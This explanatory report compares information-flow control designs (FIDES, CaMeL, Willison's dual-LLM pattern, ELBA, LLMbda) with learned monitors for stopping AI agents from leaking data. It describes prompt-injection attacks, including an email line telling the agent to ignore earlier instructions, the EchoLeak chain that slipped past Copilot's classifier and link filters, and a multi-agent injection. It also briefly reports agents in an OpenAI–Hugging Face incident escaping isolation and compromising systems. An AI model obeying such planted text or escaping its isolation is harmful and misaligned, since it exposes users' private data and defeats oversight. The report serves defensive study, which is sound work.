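# Preventing data leaks by AI agents: information-flow control compared with learned monitors

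## What is a leak by an AI agent, and what are the two ways to stop one?

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) acts on a user's behalf by reading mail and files, searching the web, sending messages and changing records. An agent leaks when protected information reaches someone who isn't authorised to have it. The agent might copy the information directly, such as a password, or reveal enough for someone to infer it, such as a vague calendar invitation from which the recipient can work out that she is about to lose her job.

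Developers have two kinds of defence against leaks. Information-flow control labels data, applies those labels to everything the agent derives from the data, and checks them against a fixed rule before anything goes out. Learned monitors are trained models that score text or actions for signs of a leak and block whatever scores above a threshold.

### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text, and other software acts on that text, for example by reading the mailbox. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the available tools with their parameters. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request to call a tool, such as "read emails, number = 3". The application parses the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation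 and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

The planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call. In the simplest agents, it passes on whatever call the model outputs, but the application doesn't have to run it. Most defences in this field act after the model outputs a call and before the application runs it.

This report uses an office example from Costa and colleagues throughout. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails the agent reads is from a stranger and contains a line telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. That line is now in the conversation along with the user's request. If the model follows it, the next tool call sends private mail to the stranger. This attack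 is called prompt injection.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the standard explanation of why a model would follow an outsider's instructions. Models follow instructions in text, and all text reaches them as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable mark of who wrote which part. Willison names three ingredients that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the outsider cannot steer the agent, and without an outbound tool the stolen data cannot reach the outsider.

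The outbound tool is the hardest of these to identify, because so many things can serve as one. Microsoft (2025) lists several routes that researchers have demonstrated or that could work in principle, including a web image whose address contains the stolen text, a link that the user clicks, and a write to a public code repository. Even whether the agent called a tool reveals one bit of information to anyone who can see the effect.

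### A leak in a real product

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's own mail, files and chats, had all three ingredients in 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the first-hand account from Aim Labs, the security research group that found the flaw. An attacker sent an employee one email from outside the company, which the employee did not have to open or click on. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Copilot's answer then caused the employee's browser to send that information to a server the attacker controlled.

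Microsoft used a classifier trained to catch emails of this kind, but it missed this one, which read like normal business correspondence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings in June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated leak and not a known theft. His company offers protective software, which is some reason to discount his superlatives, but not the demonstration.

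In June 2026, after that chain was patched, researchers at Varonis disclosed another chain of bugs in the Copilot product family, The Next Web reported. The bugs could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files after a single click on a genuine Microsoft link.

### Attackers, mistakes and misaligned models

An agent can leak data without an attacker, though prompt injection gets most of the attention. Costa and colleagues note in their threat model that even when all the data is trustworthy, models misread what users want and make unnecessary tool calls, with consequences similar to those of an attack.

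The evidence for honest mistakes has become much better in the past year. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with OpenClaw, a personal agent, on 39 sequences of everyday office and household tasks. The agent made 87 privacy failures over 240 steps. In 67 of them it completed the user's task on the same step, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not notice the failure. In one case, the user wanted to share volunteers' details with a food bank coordinator, and the agent included a volunteer's history of addiction recovery.

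Small failure rates also add up over a working day. In the main benchmark from Staab and colleagues, six models without special defences had no detected privacy failure in 68.1% to 89.5% of single steps, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences, which average about six tasks. That drop is roughly what independent steps would produce (0.895 to the sixth power is 0.51). The benchmark's designers placed sensitive facts next to the needed ones and put traps in material the agent had to forward, so these figures describe difficult days.

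*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in current commercial models. In its lead example, a recruiter asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a candidate update, and the agent passes a sensitive background-check record to the hiring manager, who didn't need it. Across 12 agents and 936 tasks, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework). I would not read those numbers as everyday leak rates, because Guo and colleagues had rewritten the instructions to make oversharing more likely, for example by asking for a briefing that stands on its own, though no instruction asked for protected information. The differences between types of data probably carry over better. Agents protected data that looks secret more reliably than facts that are sensitive only in context, leaking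 credit-card information in 17.1% of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7%.

The last possible cause is a model that works against the user because training left it with aims the user does not share. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, lists misaligned objectives alongside outside manipulation and model error, and argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. There is little direct evidence of leaks from this cause. The paper's closest case is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at both companies. The agents broke into systems rather than disclosing a user's mail, but they did so without an outsider planting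 an instruction.

The choice of defence depends partly on what causes the leak. A detector that searches incoming text for planted instructions will miss a leak in which the agent merely overshares, because there are no such instructions to find. A model acting against its user could choose the wording or route that looks most innocent, making its leaks harder to catch with any defence that relies on recognising them.

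### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control tracks data regardless of what causes a leak. It gives every piece of data a confidentiality label, which specifies who may read it, and an integrity label, which specifies whether it comes from a trusted source.

In the simplest scheme, a confidentiality label is either L (public) or H (secret), and an integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Each pair is ordered from less to more restrictive, written L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both, called their join and written ⊔. A secret joined with a public fact is secret, and trusted text joined with untrusted text is untrusted. Labels ordered this way form a lattice. Pairing the two scales gives four combined labels, from (T, L), trusted and public, up to (U, H), untrusted and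 secret.

"Secret" is too blunt for an office, where most documents are open to some people and closed to others. Costa and colleagues therefore also use sets of readers as confidentiality labels. The join is then the intersection of the sets, since only a person with permission to read both sources may read something made from both. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then

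{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A text that draws on both documents may go to B and C but not to A or D. Joining can only remove readers.

The agent's software has to apply this to the whole conversation, because it can't tell precisely which parts of the input a model used to produce its next output. Suppose the mailbox in the running example holds a progress report from a colleague, copied to the manager, and the stranger's email. Suppose also that mail from colleagues counts as trusted, and that an email's readers are its sender and recipients.

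| Data in the conversation | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | trusted | everyone |
| Colleague's report | trusted | user, colleague, manager |
| Stranger's email | untrusted | user, stranger |
| All of it joined | untrusted | user |

The model now follows the planted line and requests a call to send the top email to the stranger. Before running the call, the software checks it against the policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential action, such as sending mail, may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it. Information may be sent through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read that information. The call fails both rules, so the software doesn't send the email.

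The summary for the manager also fails the checks, because the conversation contains untrusted text and the joined label no longer includes the manager. The agent can ask the user to approve the message, or it can use one of the designs that keep the stranger's text away from the planner (the dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL, FIDES). Without a measure like these, the defence blocks the legitimate summary as well as the theft.

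Reader sets work well against honest mistakes, provided the mistake crosses an access boundary. In an example from Microsoft's June 2026 article *Information-flow control*, a user called Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who doesn't have permission to see them yet, has emailed to ask for them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

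In the background-check case, a label derived from access rights lets the disclosure through if the hiring manager happens to have access to the folder with that record. Staab and colleagues point out that confidentiality labels resemble the lists of authorised people in their benchmark, except that the agent isn't given those lists and has to infer them from the social situation. They also describe leaks in which the agent omits the protected fact but gives enough context for the recipient to deduce it.

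### Scores and thresholds

A learned monitor takes some text or a proposed action x and computes a score s(x), say between 0 and 1, for how much x looks like an attack or a leak. The developer picks a threshold t, and the software blocks or flags x whenever s(x) ≥ t. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is one such classifier, which the company trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating.

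In the running example, a monitor could check either incoming mail or outgoing actions. An incoming monitor might give the stranger's email a score of 0.92 against a threshold of 0.8 (the numbers are made up) and block it before the model sees it. If the stranger rewrites the line as a polite business request, the score might drop to 0.4 and the email would get through. An outgoing monitor could still catch the leak, because it can compare what the user asked for, a summary to the manager, with what the agent is about to do, send a different email to an unknown address. That mismatch should score high no matter how politely the stranger wrote.

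The same monitor would very likely let the manager's summary pass. Its main advantage is that it responds to what a message means in context, whereas a label records only where the contents came from. With suitable training, it could also flag the background-check record, even if the hiring manager has access to the folder. But it will miss some leaks and block some legitimate messages. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the polite rewrite, but would probably also flag colleagues who write "please forward this to finance". Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* warns customers that defences of this sort occasionally block legitimate actions.

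### What "deterministic" means here

Microsoft calls the two kinds of defence deterministic and probabilistic. By its definitions, a deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, even in a system with random components. A probabilistic defence reduces the likelihood of an attack but may not stop every instance.

The model's output is random under both approaches. If the Project X request is run a hundred times, the agent may word the summary differently each time and obey the stranger in only some runs. Information-flow control decides whether to allow a call by applying a fixed function to the labels and the policy, so if the same labels and policy led it to refuse to send that mail to the stranger once, they will do so every time, however the model came to propose it.

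I think a classifier is "probabilistic" mainly because it has no rule that covers texts nobody has tried yet, and the attacker gets to write the text. Microsoft's explanation of the term points to randomness in the system, such as the way a model samples its words, but a classifier with fixed weights can return the same score for the same text every time and still lack such a rule. With labels, nothing the stranger writes in his email can turn it into trusted mail, provided the software assigns the labels correctly. Willison objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a figure he calls a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it falls in the other 5%.

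Microsoft nevertheless recommends using both kinds together, partly because no one has found a deterministic way to recognise an injected instruction. A fixed rule also guarantees protection only in the cases it covers. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that, besides evading a classifier, got around Copilot's removal of outside links and a browser rule restricting where the page could send requests, by going through a Microsoft domain on the approved list. Microsoft's newer labelling scheme can treat links to any host not on the approved list as public channels. This would close many such routes, but data could still leak through an approved host that forwards requests to outsiders.

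## How do dual-model designs keep untrusted data out of the agent's decisions?

In the Project X example, label checks stopped the theft, but they also blocked the manager's summary because one email from a stranger had changed the label on the whole conversation. Dual-model designs try to let the summary through by having a model with no tools read the stranger's email, while a second model chooses the tool calls without ever reading that email.

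### How one email taints a conversation

Costa and colleagues' simplest labelled agent keeps one label ℓ for the whole conversation. When a message with label m arrives, the software replaces ℓ with ℓ ⊔ m. When the model requests a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument carry the label ℓ, even an argument copied straight from the user's request.

The label never becomes less restrictive during a conversation. Suppose the user follows the Project X request with "and tell Dana I'll be ten minutes late". Nothing in that message comes from the stranger, but the model writes it with the stranger's email still in its input, so the software treats it as untrusted and blocks it. Reading untrusted data unnecessarily has the same effect. In one test by Costa and colleagues, the user had named the chat channel to use, but the model still looked up the list of channels, which was untrusted.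 On the office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated applications with planted injections, turning the checks on cut this simple agent's completion rate from 75% to 37%.

One remedy is to do the sensitive work before reading untrusted data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses agents that give up their sending tool partway through a task. If an agent keeps the tool until it has read both an untrusted email and a secret, an instruction planted in the email can make it use the tool before giving it up. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the instruction can still make it send out whatever it had in memory from earlier work. Only an agent that gives up the tool before its first untrusted read is safe against every single-call injection. This doesn't help with Project X, where the agent has to read the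 mail and then send something.

Another remedy is to narrow the labels. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that a tool call picks up from inputs that had no effect on it. Its method estimates which inputs affected the call. On one small agent, it removed half of the label creep with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. None of the 34 attack calls in the test got past an integrity policy, but that is a small sample, and dropping labels based on estimates makes the protection partly statistical again. The dual-model designs instead keep the cautious labelling rule and change what enters the conversation.

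### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes values between them under names such as $VAR1.

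On the running example, the pattern works like this:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for recent emails about Project X. The controller fetches them, stores them as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the emails into a prompt for the quarantined model.
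4. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the stranger's planted line, and returns some text. The controller stores the text as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks to send $VAR2 to the manager. The controller fills in the text and sends the message.

The planted line may well take over the quarantined model at step 4, but only the privileged model can send anything, and it picks the recipient without reading the line.

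Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when that output is a choice from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list. The privileged model refers to all other output by variable name, without seeing it, because a summary of a malicious email can contain the email's malicious instruction.

Not every defence called "dual-LLM" follows this rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes one in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result for the privileged model to read. It depends on the quarantined model leaving the attack out of its summary, so it works more like a learned filter than like Willison's pattern. Its results shouldn't count as evidence for or against that pattern.

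Even a correct implementation protects only the choice of actions, so the stranger can still influence what $VAR2 contains. In Dongol's formal model of the pattern, the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer, which may draw on anything in the prompt. The manager might therefore get an empty summary, a false one, or a confidential email that was in $VAR1. If the user had said "send it to the address in the latest email", the stranger could have supplied the address too.

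Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's text may also be shown to the user, and it could, for example, persuade them to paste a block of encoded private data into an attacker's website.

### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads any mail

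CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds records of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works as a basis for their own extension. The privileged model doesn't choose calls one at a time. It writes the whole plan at the start as a program in a restricted form of Python, working from the user's request and other trusted information such as the tool descriptions. For Project X, the program might look like this:

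```python
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = query_ai_assistant(f"Summarise the progress in: {emails}", str)
send_email(manager, summary)
```

The function `query_ai_assistant` calls the quarantined model. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For each value it records the sources and the people who may read it. If the manager's address comes from the company directory, the records before the last line are:

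| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `manager` | company directory | everyone |
| `emails` | colleague, stranger | user |
| `summary` | colleague, stranger, quarantined model | user |

Before the interpreter runs `send_email`, it passes the call and these records to a policy, a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would allow this call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that forbids sending private data to someone not permitted to read it. That policy would deny the call, because the stranger's email makes the user the only permitted reader. So CaMeL keeps the stranger from adding a step to the plan, but whether the honest summary is sent depends on which policy the developer wrote.

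CaMeL's records of where data came from matter most when untrusted data supplies an argument to a tool call. In a sample plan from Nikolaou and colleagues, the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel can post a false address for Bob. The agent would then follow the steps the user wanted but send the message to the wrong person. Willison's pattern has no defence against this. CaMeL records that the address came from the channel, so a policy on recipients can block the message.

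Because the plan exists before any tool runs, software can also check it in advance. CaMeL alone would detect the problem with Bob's address only at the last line, after reading the channel and querying the quarantined model. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues turns the program into a diagram of possible states, then uses a tool called a model checker to search all the paths through it for one that breaks a rule. A typical rule forbids the agent from sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model gets a description of the offending path and tries to repair the plan. Because the checker treats the number of times a loop repeats as unknown, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

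The privileged model has to write code that handles tool results it hasn't seen, so it needs to know their format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in their tests, as CaMeL's developers had done. Untrusted data can also decide which branch of the program runs, though it can't add a branch. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show that the CaMeL interpreter's records can miss information that a program reveals by skipping an assignment.

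A more practical weakness appears when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends notifications. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary inside its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

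The researchers' fix gives each agent separate channels for instructions and for data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool result. They tested it with five models, each on 949 attacked tasks. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with the fix. They used no security policies, so the figures measure the effect of isolation alone. The attacks were fairly weak by current standards. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of general robustness.

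### FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

In CaMeL, the privileged model never finds out what the tools returned. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, goes back to choosing one call at a time, and its planner may read any result that is no more restricted than the conversation already is. The software puts everything else into variables. In simplified form, the loop is:

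```text
context = the user's request
label   = (trusted, public)

repeat:
    reply = model(context)              # the reply carries `label`
    if reply is a final answer:
        return it
    call = reply, with variable names replaced by stored values
    if call breaks the policy:
        refuse it and tell the planner
    else:
        result = run(call)
        for each part v of result:
            if label_of(v) ⊑ label:
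                add v to context
            else:
                store v in a new variable
                add only the variable's name to context
```

If `label_of(v) ⊑ label`, adding v to the context would leave the context label unchanged. Hiding v would then gain nothing, so the planner reads it directly. Otherwise, v is stored and the planner gets a name such as `#read_emails_0` instead. The stored value keeps its own label, so one tool call can combine a trusted choice of action with an untrusted argument.

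In FIDES, the planner can use a hidden value in two ways. It can call `query_llm`, which asks a quarantined model a question about the value and stores the answer in another variable. Or it can call `inspect`, which adds the value to the conversation and raises the context label accordingly. Willison's pattern has no equivalent of `inspect`. FIDES lets the planner read the stranger's email if necessary, but its policies then limit what the planner can do.

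The software labels each part of a result separately, so a single email can contain both trusted and untrusted parts. For example, a mail server can authenticate the sender's address, so the planner might see who wrote each message while the text stays hidden. Hiding part of the data can lead to odd decisions. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could read the amounts and dates but not the subject lines, which strangers can write. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without checking the subject line. No untrusted text influenced the decision, but the planner made it on incomplete evidence.

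FIDES checks calls against the same two rules that blocked the theft in the running example. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) names the rule about trusted data "trusted action" and the rule about permitted readers "permitted flow". Because each argument now has its own label, the developer can choose which arguments trusted action covers. For an email, it would normally cover the recipient but not the body.

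On the Project X request, the planner calls `read_emails` and receives variable names. It calls `query_llm` to summarise the contents and gets back `#query_llm_0`, which is labelled as untrusted and readable only by the user. Then it issues a call to send `#query_llm_0` to the manager. The call satisfies trusted action because the context is still trusted and the recipient comes from the user's request. It fails permitted flow because the manager isn't a permitted reader of the stranger's email.

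Kolluri and colleagues let a tool that sends data out run if the call satisfies either policy, so in their version the manager gets the summary. They reason that when a trusted context leads to a disclosure, the user meant it to happen. That assumes a little too much here, because the user meant the manager to have a summary but nobody has checked what is in `#query_llm_0`. If the stranger's line made the quarantined model copy a confidential letter from the same mailbox into the summary, the trusted-action policy would still let the message go to the manager. She might then read something she shouldn't, though the stranger would get nothing. A developer can prevent this by requiring both policies, but that would also block a legitimate summary.

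Attack tests by Costa and colleagues show how much of the protection comes from the policies. They used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and counted successful injections after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Against an ordinary agent without defences, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES with its policies turned off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following instructions inside it. With the policies on, none succeeded. None succeeded against a stricter agent that could never open variables, even without policies. Hiding data is therefore not enough if the planner can reveal it again and nothing checks what it does next. These were standard attacks on a model that is now old, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a current agent would be fooled.

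### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

How much an agent can do without opening a variable depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. Formally, let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let ⟦t⟧d be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data is in state d. Leaving out queries to the model, task t is data-independent if

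⋂ ⟦t⟧d ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of actions works in every case, because the agent then needs information from the data before it can choose its actions.

A task is data-independent if the agent's steps don't depend on the content of the data. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent because the agent reads three emails and sends the variable that holds them. Summarising them first is data-independent too. A quarantined model has to read the emails, and its summary depends on their content, but the agent still follows the same steps.

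The task "Check whether any of the top three emails asks for a meeting, and if so create the event" is data-dependent, because the agent should call the calendar tool only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. In FIDES, the planner has `query_llm` answer only true or false, and reads the answer. If it is true, the planner uses `query_llm` again to extract the date, time and participants into a variable, and passes the variable to the calendar tool. The true-or-false answer is still untrusted data and taints the planner's context, so the developer has to write a policy that tolerates one bit of untrusted data.

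The designs differ most on open-ended requests such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". The table assumes a policy that allows only trusted data to lead to a consequential call. The entries for Willison's pattern and CaMeL are inferred from their rules, not from tests on these four tasks.

| Task | Labels without hiding | Willison's pattern | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails | blocked | yes | yes | yes |
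| Summarise three emails and send the summary | blocked | yes | yes | yes |
| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | blocked | yes, with a fixed-choice answer | yes as an `if` in the program, unless a policy objects to the untrusted condition | yes, if the policy accepts a true-or-false answer |
| Do whatever the to-do list says | blocked | only for kinds of task on a fixed list | only for kinds of task the program foresaw | the planner can open the list, but then needs approval for consequential calls |

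Kolluri and colleagues write that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on tool results, while Peters-Gill and colleagues write that results can select a branch. These descriptions are compatible because the text of the program is fixed before any data arrives, but tool results can still affect which parts of it run.

The limitation matters more for some kinds of work than others. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks were data-dependent, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make an agent do. No design based on where data comes from can easily permit this, because an untrusted file gets the same label whether it contains the real bill or a forged one.

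### Sub-agents that keep their tools

Willison's pattern, CaMeL and FIDES all give no tools to the model that reads untrusted text. Garby and colleagues argue that this split doesn't have to be built into the agent's architecture. If software labels every value and a program can branch off a separate conversation and discard it afterwards, the programmer can isolate untrusted text wherever a task requires it.

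Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova apply a similar idea in ELBA, a system described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). The model writes short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what effects it may have on the outside world. Before a program runs, software checks its type and rejects the program if it uses an operation that isn't permitted. A program can also start a sub-agent, which is another call to a model that writes a program under the same or stricter restrictions.

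ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for information-flow control. LIO keeps a current label for each computation, raises it as the computation reads data, and stops any write that the label doesn't allow. The `toLabeled` function runs a sub-agent separately and returns its result sealed and labelled, leaving the outer agent's label unchanged.

For the Project X request, the outer agent would start a sub-agent inside `toLabeled` to read the mail and write the summary. The sub-agent can search the mailbox, read a message and then fetch an attached report the message mentions, which a quarantined model without tools could not do. If the stranger's line hijacks the sub-agent and makes it try to email the stranger, LIO blocks the email because the sub-agent's label now includes the stranger as a source. The hijacked sub-agent could still gather other private mail and put it in the summary,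 but the summary's label would include the restrictions on that mail. The outer agent does not read the sealed summary but passes it to a sending tool that checks the label.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA with four recent models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, pairing 21 user tasks with 5 attacks for 105 combinations. All four models resisted every attack with or without policies, and also under CaMeL, so the ordinary benchmark couldn't show whether the policies had any effect.

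The researchers then simulated a successful injection. Whenever a sub-agent's input contained the marker that the benchmark uses for its attacks, they deleted the sub-agent's real task and left the attacker's text as its only prompt. They ran the 105 combinations seven times, for 735 runs per model and setting:

| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
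|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The figures without policies show how often harm follows once an injection gets through, not how often these models fall for one, because the researchers forced the injection through. The 100% includes 29 runs across all the tests that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but Zhou and colleagues reclassified after checking each one by hand. In those runs the agent had opened a fixed web address, which their policies allow as long as the request carries no private data and the agent hasn't yet read any.

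A fixed rule should stop every attack it covers, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software applied the rules correctly. The policies also blocked a good deal of legitimate work, as the last column shows. Letting sub-agents keep their tools seems to recover some of the usefulness lost in CaMeL. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long to run, mainly because its agents call the model again as data comes in, whereas CaMeL writes a single program at the start.

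## What do the information-flow guarantees prove, and under which assumptions?

Unlike a benchmark, which can only show that a defence stops the attacks it includes, a proof can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the real system matches the proof's assumptions. The guarantees offered for agents differ considerably. CaMeL's guarantee limits which tool calls an agent can make, while FIDES's limits the copying of secrets. LLMbda, a newer system, has a proof covering everything an observer can learn from a program's output, with one exception.

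### Control-flow integrity

Peters-Gill and colleagues borrow the term control-flow integrity from systems security, where it means a program can follow only the paths its security policy permits. For an agent, the path is the sequence of tool calls. An agent has control-flow integrity if it follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

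In symbols, let u be the trusted information and d the data that the tools return. The planner turns u into a program P(u), and Paths(P(u)) is the set of call sequences that this program allows. Control-flow integrity then requires

calls(u, d) ∈ Paths(P(u)) for every d.

A stranger's email can't add a path to the plan, but it can affect which existing path the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.

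This protection depends on how much the plan allows. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the calls and have the agent do almost anything without leaving its plan.

Control-flow integrity also doesn't cover what tool calls contain, so CaMeL also uses policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues call a system "CaMeL-secure" under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and applies S to every tool call.

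### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

A different example shows what the two confidentiality properties cover. A user asks her agent to check a confidential redundancy list and, if Dana's name is on it, to invite Dana to a meeting on Friday. The agent takes the invitation's text from a template it fetched earlier from a public website. Nothing from the list appears in the invitation, but Dana has heard about the redundancies and can guess why she was invited.

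Costa and colleagues show that the label-tracking loop underlying FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the company's data that look the same to Dana, written d₁ =L d₂. Let g be the function that describes every change the agent makes to the data when it starts from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires

g(d₁) =L g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =L d₂.

The same g, the steps the agent followed in one case, appears on both sides of the definition, so the test is whether repeating those steps with different secrets changes the visible result. If Dana is on the list in d₁ but not in d₂, g adds an event with the template text to Dana's calendar. This has the same visible effect in both states, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. If the agent had pasted a line from the list into the invitation, repeating the steps with a different list would have produced different text, and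 the agent would have violated explicit secrecy.

Noninterference compares what the agent would actually do in each state:

if d₁ =L d₂, then run(d₁) =L run(d₂).

Dana's calendar gains an event in the run where she is on the list, but not in the run where she is off it. The two runs look different to her, so the agent violates noninterference.

The permitted-flow check in FIDES could let this invitation through, because it tests the label of the text but not the label of the decision to send it. The template, stored in a variable, has kept its public label, but the decision to send the text depended on the redundancy list.

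Costa and colleagues accept this gap because they think noninterference would make agents nearly useless. Once an agent has read a secret, its decision to make any later call might depend on that secret. Preventing this would essentially mean forbidding every call that may change public data after any call that may have read confidential data. An agent that had opened one confidential email could no longer post a public notice, even on an unrelated subject. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks data inside phone apps, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

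Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in an agent that turns text into actions. They also partly answer the complaint about usability. A program can read a confidential email in a separate conversation and then discard that conversation, so later work that doesn't use the result stays public. This doesn't help when a public action has to depend on the secret. For example, carrying out the request "Accept the client's invitation if I'm free on Friday" reveals something about a private calendar however the programmer arranges the conversations, so noninterference requires someone to authorise the release. Costa and colleagues are right about such requests, which are ordinary office work.

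| Property | What it still allows | System |
|---|---|---|
| Control-flow integrity | Untrusted data can affect the contents of calls and select planned branches | CaMeL |
| Explicit secrecy | Secrets can affect which calls the agent makes, and in what order | FIDES |
| Termination-insensitive noninterference | Secrets can affect whether the program finishes | LLMbda |

CaMeL has no comparable proof. According to Garby and colleagues, its developers call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. The FIDES proof assumes that the model is a deterministic function, but real models usually sample their output randomly.

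### The LLMbda theorem

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents that extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. It adds operations to send a prompt, receive a reply, and branch or clear a conversation. Every value carries a label, and a program can run a model's reply as code. Garby and colleagues' main theorem establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for every program in the language. The FIDES proof instead covers one agent loop with any set of tools.

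The name is easiest to explain from its last word:

- Noninterference means that if two starting states look the same to an observer, the results should look the same too. The observer sees every value whose label is at or below some level m.
- Probabilistic means that the theorem compares the chances of each visible result. Comparing single runs wouldn't work, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.
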